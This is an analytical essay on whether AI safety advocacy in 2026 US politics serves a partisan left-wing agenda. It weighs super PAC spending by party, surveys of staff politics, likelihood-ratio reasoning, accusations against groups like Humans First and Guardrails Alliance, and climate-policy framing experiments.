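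In February 2026 Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. The company was then in a dispute with Trump's Pentagon, so the appointment may have been meant to improve relations with the administration. Most large companies in Washington recruit from whichever party is in power.

### Political views in the field

Effective altruists are mostly on the left. Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, regularly surveys its members. In the 2019 survey, which had about 2,500 respondents, 72% placed themselves on the left or centre-left and about 3% on the right or centre-right. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed more than 100 grant-funded AI alignment researchers in 2024 and found that they also leaned left and that hardly any were conservative.

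American academics also lean left, but less heavily than effective altruists. The Higher Education Research Institute at UCLA surveyed about 20,000 college teachers in 2016–17. About 60% called themselves liberal or far left and 12% conservative or far right, a ratio of about five to one, compared with about 24 to one among effective altruists.

Technology workers may be politically closer to effective altruists, though the best-known evidence comes from donations. In 2020 *Wired* found that employees of six large technology companies had given nearly 20 times as much to Biden as to Trump. Donors are a small and unusually political part of any workforce, so the figure probably exaggerates the industry's overall lean.

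Critics are therefore right about the political lean of the field's staff, but they can't infer from it what the organisations want. Many respondents to the effective altruism survey live outside the United States, where "centre-left" may mean something different. The survey also asked people to place themselves on a political scale, not whether they support a basic income or a tax on AI use.

The political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra, with the journalist Greg Ferenstein, asked more than 600 technology entrepreneurs about specific policies. In a 2019 paper, they reported that the entrepreneurs were about as favourable to redistribution as other Democrats but much more hostile to regulation, especially of labour. AI safety organisations do not simply repeat the politics of the industry around them. In their own documents, they ask for nearly the reverse, with a lot of regulation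 and little redistribution.

### Spending by party in the 2026 midterms

Election spending is better evidence than opinions, because donors give up money and leave a public record. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates if it does not coordinate with them. It must name its donors, but a nonprofit that gives it money doesn't have to name its own. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and such nonprofits by late September. That is about a third of what Coefficient Giving has spent on AI risk in a decade.

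Two large networks competed. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists the network's main donors as Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has received money from Anthropic and its staff.

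Both networks have one arm for each party. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads Public First's Democratic arm, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, leads its Republican arm, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The Democratic arm is called Jobs and Democracy, and the Republican arm is called Defending Our Values. Public First's organisers evidently think jobs are the better theme for Democrats.

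The table gives spending for and against candidates by party. The Public First figures are from 1 December and combine those in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. The Leading the Future figures come from Citation Needed.

| Network | For Democrats | For Republicans | Against Democrats | Against Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | $17.9M | $7.0M | – | $1.4M | $26.4M |
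| Leading the Future | $10.6M | $18.8M | $8.2M | – | $37.6M |

Transformer, a publication on AI politics, has ties to one side because the journalism nonprofit it belongs to receives funding from Coefficient Giving. But Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that its data comes from Federal Election Commission filings, which others can check. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses the same filings, lists $26.8 million for Public First and $36.0 million for Leading the Future up to 11 November.

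Gage's post-election guide gives only $27.9 million for the industry's side. PaidForPolitics gives the same figure for the industry's spending in support of candidates, so Gage's number probably leaves out the $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent opposing one candidate. If so, her total of $72.3 million for all AI-focused committees is too low by about the same amount. Stan (2026) puts the total at $79 million in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

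Public First spent about two and a half times as much for Democrats as for Republicans because of one race. It spent $15.0 million supporting Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He was running in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat that the party was going to win whichever candidate it chose. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million trying to defeat him, which was all of its spending against Democrats. Excluding the Bores race, Public First spent $2.9 million for Democrats and $7.0 million for Republicans.

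PaidForPolitics counts only $1.1 million of Public First's spending, about 4% of the network's total, in general-election races that had been called by mid-November. A front for the Democratic Party would also have concentrated on contests between the parties. Leading the Future spent more on the general election, but mostly in safe seats. Just before the election, Sledge calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

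The table also leaves out advertising by Public First's parent nonprofit, Public First Action. In July, the nonprofit announced a $15 million campaign for Republicans who had supported AI safeguards, including Senators Hawley, Cotton and Moody, starting with more than $7 million of advertising (Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*). If it spent the whole amount, the network spent more supporting Republicans than Democrats, even with Bores included.

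Some individual donors also supported both sides. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave $100,000 each to the Democratic and Republican arms, and Todor Markov of Meta gave $50,000 to each. Donors who only wanted Democrats to win would be very unlikely to fund the Republican arm.

Much of Public First's list doesn't fit the tactic Democratic groups used in 2022, when they helped some hard-line Republicans win primaries because those candidates seemed easier to beat. Public First backed Kevin Hern in Oklahoma and Celeste Maloy in Utah, where Democrats seldom win whomever the Republicans nominate.

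The better objection is that the public does not know who most of the donors are. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the $80 million total at the end of June, when Anthropic had given $20 million. Gage puts the company's giving at $40 million by November. Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be used to influence federal elections, but a restricted gift can free other money for that purpose. Named donors account for only a small part of the rest. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) lists $1 million from Amodei and reports that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the Public First super PAC more than $2 million.

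Even Transformer, a publication sympathetic to AI safety, has criticised this secrecy in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Nobody outside the organisation can rule out that large Democratic donors gave the undisclosed money. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, also keeps its donors secret.

### The groups that mostly opposed Republicans

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together fit the accusation much better. One of Tomorrow Together's leaders, Rob Flaherty, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and the group opposed six candidates in the general election, all Republicans. Guardrails Alliance opposed four Republicans and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California. Gage counts eleven targets, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so the two groups opposed ten people, nine of them Republicans.

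Two of those Republicans, Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, had backed the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, the bipartisan bill to collect better data on AI and jobs. Tomorrow Together spent money to defeat both, although a group mainly seeking government action on AI-related job loss had some reason not to oppose them. This is some of the best evidence from 2026 that party mattered more than policy to at least one participant in this dispute.

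There are other explanations. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI-industry money politically toxic, and a group with that aim would target candidates based on who supported them rather than which bills they had sponsored. Leading the Future spent more on Republicans, so there were more Republicans to choose from.

Gage classes both groups as AI Populists, outside the safety faction, though workers in the AI industry have given money to Guardrails Alliance. She puts total spending by safety and populist committees at $44.4 million. Public First spent about 60% of that, and these two groups and several smaller committees spent the other $18 million or so. Counting the whole total as "pro-safety" money makes safety spending look more Democratic than the largest safety network's own filings support.

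### The Democratic wave

Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans in November, so almost any group that opposed Republicans could claim success. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* measures how much of each group's general-election spending backed the winner. The share was 3% of $345.1 million for SLF PAC, which supports Republican Senate candidates, and 100% of $281.5 million for its Democratic counterpart, WinSenate. For the main House groups, it was 4% on the Republican side and 91% on the Democratic side. None of these groups campaigns mainly on AI.

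The AI committees' results follow the same pattern. The Democrats Public First backed won in the general election, while its Republicans mostly lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception. Leading the Future entered three competitive general-election races, backed the Republican in each, and lost all three. It spent the most, $4.8 million, on Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race.

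Every target of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together lost. If each of the nine Republicans already had a 90% chance of losing and their races were independent, all nine would lose 39% of the time (0.9<sup>9</sup>) without any effect from the advertising. The races were not independent, because one national swing affected them all, and this makes nine losses even less surprising. A Democratic wave can't explain Gomez's defeat, but that is only one race.

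Bores's primary is a slightly better test of what the money could do, because no Republican could win it. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, and Bores still lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters hardly rejected the cause. Leading the Future's attacks may have worked, or Lasher might have won anyway.

AI may still have affected the wider election. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, thought AI had probably touched on issues that did decide votes, including the economy and anger about corruption. Their claim is about voters' concerns, so it does not show that advertisements by AI committees changed the result.

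Donors may still have learned something from the campaign. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future had reported no new donations for the third quarter. A bad year for its candidates will probably not help it raise more from Republicans, but it still has just over $20 million to spend.

### A worked calculation

The likelihood ratio helps explain why a group's spending should count more than its staff's opinions. Suppose you think a group has a 30% chance of having a partisan agenda, or odds of 3 to 7. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

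| Evidence | Probability if the agenda is partisan | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most staff lean left | 95% | 75% | 1.27 | 35% |
| The group spends for only one party | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 66% |

How much a piece of evidence changes the estimate depends on how much its probability differs between the two columns. A left-leaning staff hardly changes the estimate, because it is likely whether or not the group is partisan. One-party spending changes it a lot, because a group that cared only about AI policy would usually find allies in both parties. This is true even though left-leaning staff are a little more common in partisan groups than one-party spending is.

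The two ratios can be multiplied only if, within each kind of group, the staff's politics are unrelated to how the group spends. Multiplying them would raise the estimate to 71%, but staff politics and spending are probably related. Left-leaning staff know more Democrats and may find Democratic candidates more persuasive, even if they have no wish to serve the party.

Suppose that among groups without a partisan agenda, 25% of those with left-leaning staff spend for only one party, but only 5% of the others do. Since 75% of these groups have left-leaning staff, the average is still 20% (0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 5%). Suppose also that partisan groups spend for one party 90% of the time, whatever their staff's politics. For a group with left-leaning staff, the ratio for one-party spending is then 90/25, or 3.6, instead of 4.5. Multiplying 3.6 by 1.27 gives about 4.6, which makes the estimate 66%,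 almost the same as the estimate from spending alone.

This matters for Weiss-Blatt's map and Sacks's list of facts. A Democratic donor, left-leaning staff and former Biden officials may share one cause and so may not be three independent pieces of evidence, because people in the same cities with similar educations tend to know, hire and fund one another. Each new example of such ties should move the estimate less than the one before.

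The same method can also lower the estimated probability that a group is partisan. The table assumes that 10% of partisan groups and 80% of non-partisan groups would spend for both parties, a ratio of one eighth. Evidence that a group spent for both parties would therefore lower the probability that it is partisan from 30% to about 5%. However, a partisan group might spend on a few opponents for show. If 30% of partisan groups spent for both parties, rather than 10%, the probability would fall only to about 14%.

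Public First's record is closer to this case, while Tomorrow Together's is closer to one-party spending. Because the results differ by group, a critic should apply the method to each one separately rather than to "AI safety" as a whole.

### The genetic fallacy

Even if one of these groups has a partisan agenda, its warning about AI and jobs could still be correct. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Moskovitz's donations to Clinton, for example, don't affect whether unemployment will reach 10%. Adelstein made the same point to Roytburg when he said that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

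The same rule applies to the critics. Andreessen gave $25 million to defeat stricter AI regulation and invests in companies that such regulation might hurt. Neither fact weakens his argument that cheaper production creates new demand for workers. Anyone who wants to refute that argument has to discuss prices and wages.

Calling a group partisan is a claim about why it acts, so its donors are relevant evidence. But it is a fallacy to conclude that the group's claims are false because partisan donors funded them, without examining the claims.

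Funding can also be a good reason for caution when outsiders can't check a claim. If an employee says an unpublished test showed that their company's model is dangerous, you have to rely partly on the employee's honesty, and a financial interest in the answer should lower your confidence. That interest matters much less if the employee publishes the test and other people get the same result.

The hardest problem is that donors can select which questions get studied. A donor can pay a hundred honest researchers to look for dangers and nobody to look for benefits. Even if every paper were accurate, the public would get a one-sided picture. Weiss-Blatt's map is most useful as a warning about this, since a few donors did pay for much of the early work on existential risk. The remedy is to look for research that other people funded, and there is plenty on jobs, including payroll studies by university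 economists and government employment figures.

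## Telling coalition-building from pretext

Donations and careers are only indirect evidence of what people want, but some strategists have written down their reasoning, mostly for readers who already fear advanced AI. Several of them treat the issue of lost jobs as a means to another end, which is the critics' strongest evidence. But allies often want different things. A union could support a halt to AI development to save jobs, while a safety group supports the same halt to prevent extinction. This is coalition-building as long as each group means the reason it gives. If either gives a reason it doesn't believe or care about, that reason is a pretext.

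### Using unrest to win a ban

*Automation and Its Discontents*, by the University of Oslo philosophers Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, proposes using anger over automation to win a lasting international ban on frontier AI research.

The paper starts from an argument by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that preventing small AI accidents may make extinction more likely, because a public that has seen no harm will not support a ban. They would therefore let some accidents happen and use them as warnings. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is morally permissible to allow serious harm for such an uncertain benefit. They also doubt that useful accidents will occur, because an accident would have to be bad enough to alarm people but still leave recovery possible, and a dangerous system might behave well until nobody could stop it.

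They expect job losses to be a more dependable warning. If AI replaced workers quickly, unions would organise across borders, and business owners who feared ruin might join them. Together they could force governments to freeze AI at a level that no longer threatened jobs, which would also protect everyone from extinction. The plan depends on automation being fast, because if it were slow, displaced workers would find other jobs or blame themselves for not learning new skills, and governments could calm the rest with small concessions.

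In the short run, the argument may favour the unusual course of speeding up automation and opposing policies that soften its effects. The paper's examples of such policies are labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a basic income. Sterri and Skjelbred write that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion."

Sacks says safety advocates use fear of catastrophe to get a welfare state. The Oslo plan would use unemployment to prevent a catastrophe, and it treats the welfare state as an obstacle. A critic can fairly call the plan manipulative, but not redistributive.

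The plan does involve deception, though. It is hard to lead workers against automation after helping to cause it, so Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some safety advocates speed automation up while others organise the workers it harms. They admit that the plan, which they published in a philosophy journal, might defeat itself if the public found out.

They also openly acknowledge that unemployed experts might help terrorists, voters might turn to authoritarians, and tension between countries might lead to nuclear war. Anyone who worries about unemployment because it weakens a society's resilience should therefore reject the plan.

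Nothing in the paper suggests that a real organisation has adopted the Oslo plan. Sterri and Skjelbred treat the "AI safety community" as roughly a single agent that follows whatever strategy it is given, and they call this an idealisation. Safety groups did ally with unions in 2026, as groups following the plan would, but groups that sincerely shared the unions' worries would have done the same. Evidence that the same groups were working to speed up automation would better distinguish the two. The closest example in the documents coded earlier is the request by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) for faster data-centre permits, but a group writing to the Trump administration had more obvious reasons to ask for those. The submission also asked for more vocational training, which under the Oslo plan would count as reducing the harm from automation.

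### Jobs as a way in

The AI Populists come closer to what critics describe. The "organizing gateways" that Gage describes lead from worries such as job loss to left-wing demands about power and wealth. She adds that the faction's main source of popular pressure is the campaign for a moratorium on data centres, which its members hope will make people more open to wider rules. But they attract people mainly through concerns about electricity bills and lost jobs rather than extinction.

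In November 2026 somebody from this faction urged safety advocates directly to learn from the populist left, in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. The writer had run the general election campaign of Zohran Mamdani, the democratic socialist mayor of New York, and was by then a senior adviser to Guardrails Alliance.

The adviser describes the fight for AI safety as "a campaign to put significant checks on corporate power". Any rule that greatly reduces existential risk, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, will also reduce AI companies' profits, so safety advocates should expect both OpenAI and Anthropic to oppose it. The adviser adds that companies also weaken society's resilience to catastrophe when their products deny people health benefits, replace jobs without compensation or enter schools as chatbots,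 so laws against those harms belong in the same campaign.

The first step is sound, because a company that has to stop training its best model will lose money. But a measure that costs companies money does not necessarily make AI safer. A tax on last year's profits, for example, might not stop a dangerous experiment this year. The argument from resilience has the same limits here as when philosophers made it, and it supports emergency help for displaced workers more strongly than it supports a general campaign against large companies.

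themayadecline states two goals, "AI safety and shared benefits". Critics can fairly call the second one left-wing, but nobody had to leak a document to find it. The post is also evidence that AI safety was not yet a left-wing campaign in late 2026, since the adviser would have had little reason to ask its supporters to become something they already were.

Other advocates want to use near-term worries to get people to take extinction seriously. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains existential risk to the general public. He says extinction is his primary concern, but advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination", including concerns about children and data centres. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how to use a populist movement that is "happening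 regardless" when superintelligence is very near.

Alexander McCoy, who then ran left-wing outreach for Humans First, told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw crowds that protests about extinction would not. He called the first four issues "symptoms" of a disease, which he described as unaccountable billionaires trying to concentrate power. He thought people who worried about extinction were fighting the same disease.

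Sherman's goal is to prevent extinction, and McCoy combines that goal with a left-wing one. Neither is using extinction as a pretext for redistribution. Sherman's remark does support a milder complaint, that some advocates choose which harms to talk about based on what the public will listen to. Nearly every campaign does this. It becomes dishonest if the campaigner thinks the harm is imaginary, and nothing Sherman says suggests that he thinks that.

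### The argument over a second cause

Many people in AI safety think this strategy is a mistake. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and raises money to deflect it, but she also keeps posting about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will start to wonder whether the asteroid is real.

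The essay accepts that AI safety is political, since its advocates ask governments to regulate companies and sign treaties. It calls such politics "load-bearing" because the mission can't do without it. It calls everything else, from immigration to housing policy, "hobby politics" that uses up credibility the whole movement shares. Its warning example is climate change, which became a partisan issue despite its universal message. Industries with money at stake worked to make the cause look left-wing, the proposed solutions resembled things the left already wanted, and activists helped those industries by taking up other left-wing causes.

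The proposed remedy is that organisations should endorse nobody, except perhaps on AI safety grounds, and hold no official opinions on other subjects. People in public roles should keep their pet causes to themselves, and the movement should recruit champions in both parties. A movement that followed all three rules would make fewer left-wing demands, whatever its staff believed in private. Sacks might call the rule about pet causes advice to hide one's politics, but it covers causes unrelated to AI.

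The essay does not make the argument that would settle whether job loss is a second cause. One of its central aims is that humanity "is not fully disempowered". If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people lose control of their institutions as they lose their economic value, then job loss bears directly on that aim. If extinction is the only danger, a campaign for retraining looks more like a separate cause, as zoning reform is for the astronomer.

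One reader replied that safety advocates had been too "allergic to the left" and so had gone to work for AI companies that then raced one another. The reader argued that a left-wing movement would have taught them to distrust the profit motive. The essayist answered that most of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, so an alliance would tie safety advocates to people who reject their main premise. The essayist also pointed out that Republicans were in power and that some of them, including Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, took the danger seriously.

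Leicht has a different objection to a broad coalition. Transformer reports that he fears a movement that takes up everybody's concerns will drop extinction, because popular demands will displace it in the final law. McCoy replied that Congress would pass something anyway, and that the constituencies that showed up would shape it. Both men were arguing about how to get existential risk into legislation, which suggests that it is not just a cover for another agenda.

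*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), another LessWrong post, took the opposite view at the end of November 2026, arguing that partisan support does little harm to a cause that is already popular. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which read number plates, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed with him on this. Trump gave way on tariffs and on his deployment in Minneapolis after fierce partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular. Partisan criticism did not push Biden towards a looser border policy, because the public already thought his policy was too loose.

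These are anecdotes, and someone looking for the opposite pattern could find examples too. They also concern fairly simple questions, and a conservative who agrees with Sanders about cameras may feel differently about an international treaty on AI chips. The post is probably right that an issue can stay popular despite an unpopular supporter. But an organisation promoting that issue can still lose access to one party's legislators, and the asteroid essay is largely about that kind of credibility. Climate-policy experiments offer a better test of how bundling affects voters.

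The post serves the same goal as the essay it contradicts. Garrison wants a freeze or pause on frontier development and thinks Trump may be the only person who can deliver one, and therefore favours both help from partisans with large audiences and more money for right-wing groups that work on AI risk.

Talking about jobs also doesn't commit a group to the left's remedies. A commenter on Transformer warned against making AI safety another part of a "lefty-activist omnicause". The commenter thought mass unemployment and a permanent basic income would horrify the populist right if advocates described them in the right's own terms, much as Geoffrey Miller had done at the National Conservatism conference.

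### Humans First and the charge of infiltration

Outreach to conservatives has also drawn accusations, mainly against Humans First. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel, reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California. Schachtel says the centre has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the group's organisers, confirmed the centre's role to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, saying the centre had incubated Humans First and given it a start-up loan, which the group would repay from donations.

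At first the group tried to bring left and right together. Ornstein had worked for the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposed Trump, and McCoy had helped organise events for Kamala Harris. Its conservatives included Amy Kremer, who co-founded Women for Trump, and Joe Allen, who had covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room*. In March 2026 about 75 people came to the group's town hall in a Manhattan church. During the meeting, Sacks shared an article by Schachtel and called the group "a censorship power play". The post had more than 21 million views, according to NBC News, and Elon Musk shared it, calling it "troubling".

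Schachtel argues that effective altruism's donors are Bay Area progressives whom conservatives distrust, so the movement needed an organisation that seemed to come from someone else. He thinks its aim is to control what AI systems may say. Like most versions of the charge against Humans First, his does not concern jobs or redistribution. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, published in the conservative *Stanford Review*, likewise accuses effective altruists of a premeditated effort to win support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. This accusation concerns safety policy, and many effective altruists openly want a slowdown.

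Schachtel also concedes that the AI scepticism of Bannon and Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster, may be genuine. The organisers, he writes, "didn't build these views. They harvested them." But coalition-builders bring together people who already agree. Doing so would be deceptive only if the organisers misled their recruits about who they were or what they wanted.

A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer in charge. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the joint version had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right used different language and worked in different ways. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, gave a less charitable explanation, accusing effective altruists of spending $5.9 billion in six years and hiring Republican lobbyists "to provide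 them cover". That sum is about eleven times what Justen reports Coefficient Giving has put into AI risk since 2016, so it probably includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI.

Some of the denials are more convincing than others. Allen told NBC News that he had not been "head-hunted and stooged", and his years of hostility to AI make that believable. Kremer said that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and was already independent when she joined. The Center for AI Safety wrote that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better, but its denial is weaker because it had accepted millions from the movement's largest funder.

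### When everything counts as proof

Critics who accept all these charges treat a left-wing message from a safety group as proof of a left-wing agenda, and a right-wing message as proof that the group is disguising one. This reasoning is flawed because no message could count as evidence against such an agenda.

Likelihood ratios show why it is a mistake to count both left-wing and right-wing messages as evidence of a hidden left-wing agenda. Suppose every group uses one kind of message or the other, and groups without a hidden agenda use each half the time. If groups with a hidden left-wing agenda used left-wing messages 70% of the time, a left-wing message would be evidence of the agenda, with a ratio of 70/50, or 1.4. But they would use right-wing messages only 30% of the time, so a right-wing message would have a ratio of 30/50, or 0.6, and be evidence against the agenda. For both ratios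 to be above 1, the two percentages for groups with the agenda would have to add up to more than 100%.

Critics can avoid this problem by being more specific. A group with a hidden agenda might be especially likely to approach conservatives while concealing who pays for it. Critics would then have to prove the concealment, because that is the evidence against the group. Open outreach to conservatives would still count in the group's favour.

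Defenders make the same mistake if they excuse every left-wing message as coalition-building and take every right-wing one as proof of balance, because then no evidence could show that a group's safety advocacy is a pretext.

### Three tests

The first test is whether a group would drop its social-policy demand if the problem it cites were solved. Keeping the demand is not a sign of pretext if the group gave another reason for it from the start. Outsiders usually have to judge this from the group's past statements, but after a partial success, such as the passage of a safety law, they can also see what the group asks for next.

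The second test is whether a group accepts measures against AI risk that the left dislikes. ARI faced something like this choice in 2026, according to Leicht. A federal draft offered real safety gains in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and ARI ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan. Leicht says the advertisements ignored the draft's safety merits and linked overriding state laws to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings.

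This counts against ARI, but not heavily. Trahan is a Democrat, so the campaign was hardly a favour to her party. Some Republican governors also oppose preemption, and a group could sincerely think that the state laws were worth more than the draft. The advertisements' omissions are more troubling, because a group that turns down a safety measure should be willing to explain why the alternative is safer.

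The third test is whether a group says the same thing in private as in public. Campaigners may reasonably emphasise electricity bills to one audience and bioweapons to another. Contradiction is the sign of a pretext, as when leaders warn the public about unemployment but tell one another they don't expect any. The Oslo plan would fail this test if anyone carried it out, because half its participants would be causing the harm the other half protested against.

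### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance began in June 2026 with money from technology workers, unions and parents. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) put the total at about $5 million. Progressive organisers lead the group. One of them, Shaunna Thomas, told the *New York Times*, in a remark Blavity reprinted, that people could still "stop this autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector". The group's first advertisements cost $250,000 and defended Alex Bores. Wimbish reported in *The American Prospect* that they attacked "AI oligarchs" and one of Trump's biggest donors for trying to buy a seat in Congress.

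The group would probably keep its social demands if AI became safe. Its adviser lists shared benefits as a separate goal and expects the struggle to last for decades after Congress passes basic regulation. The group has always given separate reasons for opposing corporate power, so continuing to oppose it would not mean that the concern about safety had been a pretext.

There is little evidence on whether it would accept a safety measure that the left disliked. Few progressives would object to the pauses and bans that its adviser mentions. Its election spending shows some independence from the Democratic Party but not from the left. The only Democrat it opposed in the general election, Jimmy Gomez, was running against a democratic socialist, as Curi reported.

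The group's message is fairly consistent across audiences. Its adviser wrote more about existential risk on LessWrong than one would expect in a campaign advertisement, but made the same attack on corporate power that its founders make in public.

Guardrails Alliance therefore has a left-wing agenda, as critics say, but its leaders don't hide it. The group is poor evidence about the older safety organisations, since Gage puts it in a different faction. That distinction will matter much less if those organisations follow the advice of the group's adviser and start describing safety as a fight against corporate power.

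### Humans First

The first test hardly applies to Humans First, because the group has few social-policy demands to drop. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), more than 60 Trump allies signed the group's letter in May 2026, which asks for compulsory tests of dangerous models, compares AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and warns about bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure. The group's tagline, that technology should "serve humans" and "not replace them", expresses a worry about jobs but does not ask for a transfer of income.

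Humans First does well on the second test. It supports a Florida bill, backed by DeSantis, that would require children to get a parent's permission before opening accounts with companion chatbots. Spitfire News, whose reporter attended the Manhattan meeting, objected from the left that such laws can force adults to upload identity documents and that Republicans would enforce them. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reports that when Trump signed a weaker oversight order than the group had wanted, Kremer still called it a win. A left-wing front would probably not have given Trump that credit.

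The group's record on candour is mixed. In Manhattan, the speakers all had left-wing backgrounds and mentioned the Florida bill only briefly. Weeks later, Kremer (2026) told conservatives in a newspaper column that their movement was not for sale and complained of "globalist money". But the group's conservatives already appeared throughout its social media accounts, and an organiser told Spitfire News about the Center for AI Safety as soon as the reporter asked about funding. Schachtel is right that the group should have named its founders on its website.

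"Grassroots" was therefore a misleading description when the group began, because professionals at a safety organisation set it up and lent it money before it had many members. But neither its origins nor its later conduct suggests a hidden programme of redistribution. If Humans First is a front for anything, it is for rules on dangerous AI, which it asks for under its own name. It also asked politicians to refuse money from a list of companies that included Anthropic, which would be odd if it were working for Anthropic's allies. A list of its current donors would help settle whether the Center for AI Safety or effective altruists still influence it.

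## Measuring how the framing affects public support

Voters react to what a campaign says, whatever its motives. A call for a basic income can win support even if the group making it is cynical, and it can damage a sincere group's cause if it makes conservatives doubt that AI is dangerous. Advocates who disagree about combining AI safety with economic policy have mostly argued from anecdotes. Experiments are better evidence, but the most relevant ones are about climate change.

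### Solution aversion

People sometimes doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. Psychologists call this solution aversion. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested for it in four studies, three on environmental issues and one on crime.

Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes the main climate experiment. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy to address this. Some saw a carbon tax or other regulation, while others saw a free-market approach such as innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted when the policy was regulation, compared with 55% when it was a free-market approach. The type of policy made no difference to what Democrats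 believed.

A proposal for a carbon tax is not evidence about how fast the planet is warming, so these Republicans seem to have reasoned badly. But they may also have guessed from the proposal that the statement came from an environmental group and trusted it less, which is not foolish. A safety organisation would lose the same people's support under either explanation.

Liberals did something similar in the crime study. When the proposed answer to violent break-ins was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

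The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If 120 people were divided equally by party and remedy, each remedy group would have 30 Republicans, and the margin of error on the 33-point gap would be about 23 points either way. The effect is probably real, but it could be much smaller than the headline figures.

Solution aversion predicts that Republicans will find a forecast of AI job losses less believable when it is paired with a basic income than when it is paired with Hawley's reporting rule. The theory can't establish why a particular person rejects a forecast. David Sacks rejects both the forecasts and the remedies, which is consistent with solution aversion but also with an honest reading of the employment figures.

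### Adding social policy to climate policy

A larger study had more encouraging results for campaigners. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) surveyed 2,476 Americans in June and July 2019. At the time, some Democrats were promoting a Green New Deal that combined clean energy with reforms to health care, wages and housing.

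The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people see two imaginary packages at a time and say which they prefer. Each feature of a package is chosen at random, independently of the others, so researchers can estimate how much it raises or lowers the package's chance of being preferred, averaged over the other features. The packages varied in six ways, allowing 1,440 combinations: the social programme, the economic programme, the carbon tax, household energy costs, government spending and the parties of the sponsors. Each person compared three pairs, which gave 14,856 judgements of packages in total.

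A job guarantee, for example, raised the share of comparisons a package won by 12 percentage points over having no economic programme. Packages must win half their comparisons on average. If the four economic options came up equally often, packages with no economic programme won about 43% of the time and those with a job guarantee about 55%.

| Policy added to the climate package | Change in support, everyone | Effect on Republicans |
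|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 points | No clear loss |
| Affordable housing | +11 | No clear change |
| Unionised clean-energy jobs | +10 | No clear loss |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 | No clear change |
| Free college tuition | +8 | Loss |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 | Loss |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 | No clear loss |

Every addition made the package more popular overall, and only two of the seven clearly lowered support among Republicans. Retraining and guaranteed jobs, the additions closest to what people propose for workers displaced by AI, were not among those two. But Democrats liked the economic programmes more than Republicans did, so adding them can raise overall support and still widen the gap between the parties.

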